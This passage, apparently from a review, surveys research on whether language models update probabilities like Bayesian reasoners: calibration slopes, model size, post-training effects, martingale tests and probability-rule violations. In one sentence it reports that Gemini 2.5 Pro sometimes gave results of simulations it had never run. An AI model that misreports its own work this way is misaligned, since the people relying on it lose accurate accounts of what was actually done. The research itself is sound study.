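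Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between expected and actual changes in log odds ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for the models in the main results. It rose with model size in five families, with one exception. The models moved their odds in the right direction in 64 to 76 per cent of cases, but all of them moved their odds too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.46, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 typically multiplied them by about 1.9.

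The objection about unfamiliar prompts weakens the correlation less than it weakens the coin experiments. The objection about exchangeability still applies to the shortfall, because the test compares texts in which the author comes first with texts in which the remark comes first. An ideal predictor would be guaranteed to pass only if the order of the two sentences made no difference in the corpus. Errors in measuring the expected change would also flatten the slope.

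The effect of model size depends on the test. Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the same family, Imran and colleagues found that the correlation rose from 0.51 at 0.2 billion parameters to 0.68 at 12 billion.

### The effect of post-training

Many of the tested models had gone through further training after pretraining, which can change their forecasts. Further training could explain GPT-4's failures, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a reason GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3. It cannot explain the Gaussian results, where GPT-3 failed and GPT-3.5 was the only model without a clear violation. Nor can it explain the neglect of stated biases that Gupta and colleagues found, or any of Imran and colleagues' results, because these come from base models. The drift in repeated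 answers and the finding that order dependence does little harm come mainly from instruction-tuned models, so they may not hold for base models.

Later training can also make a model more Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user after seeing the user's earlier choices. The original 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. Agreement was 84 per cent after fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations and 69 per cent after fine-tuning on the user's true choices. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model.

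### Stated beliefs

A martingale test need not assume exchangeability if it tracks the probability of one fixed proposition. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance that a bill will pass should expect their later estimates to average 60 per cent, whatever order the news arrives in. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models' written reasoning about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of scientific papers. It regressed each change in belief on the belief before it. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

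The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions, and in the forecasting tests larger violations were associated with less accurate predictions. The replies about exchangeability and artificial data do not explain this result, but post-training might, because the tested models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The measurement is also indirect, because a second model scored how confident each passage sounded and may have rated firm conclusions as more confident than tentative openings. The actual probability that a model will end with "yes" always has the martingale property along its own sampled text, by the chain rule.

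*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) removed the problem of the unknown prior by stating the prior in the prompt. Models had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments, given the prior over eight classes and the probabilities of the results. All five models tested diverged substantially from the exact posterior without step-by-step reasoning, but three recent models came close to it with reasoning. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the results of simulations it had not run. When it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian predictor.

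Filbry and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating exceeding different thresholds. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers broke each rule of probability more than half the time for almost every model. When they were asked in one conversation, the failure rate was 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. These tests measure how well post-trained models calculate and state probabilities, which is a different ability from making Bayesian forecasts of the next token.
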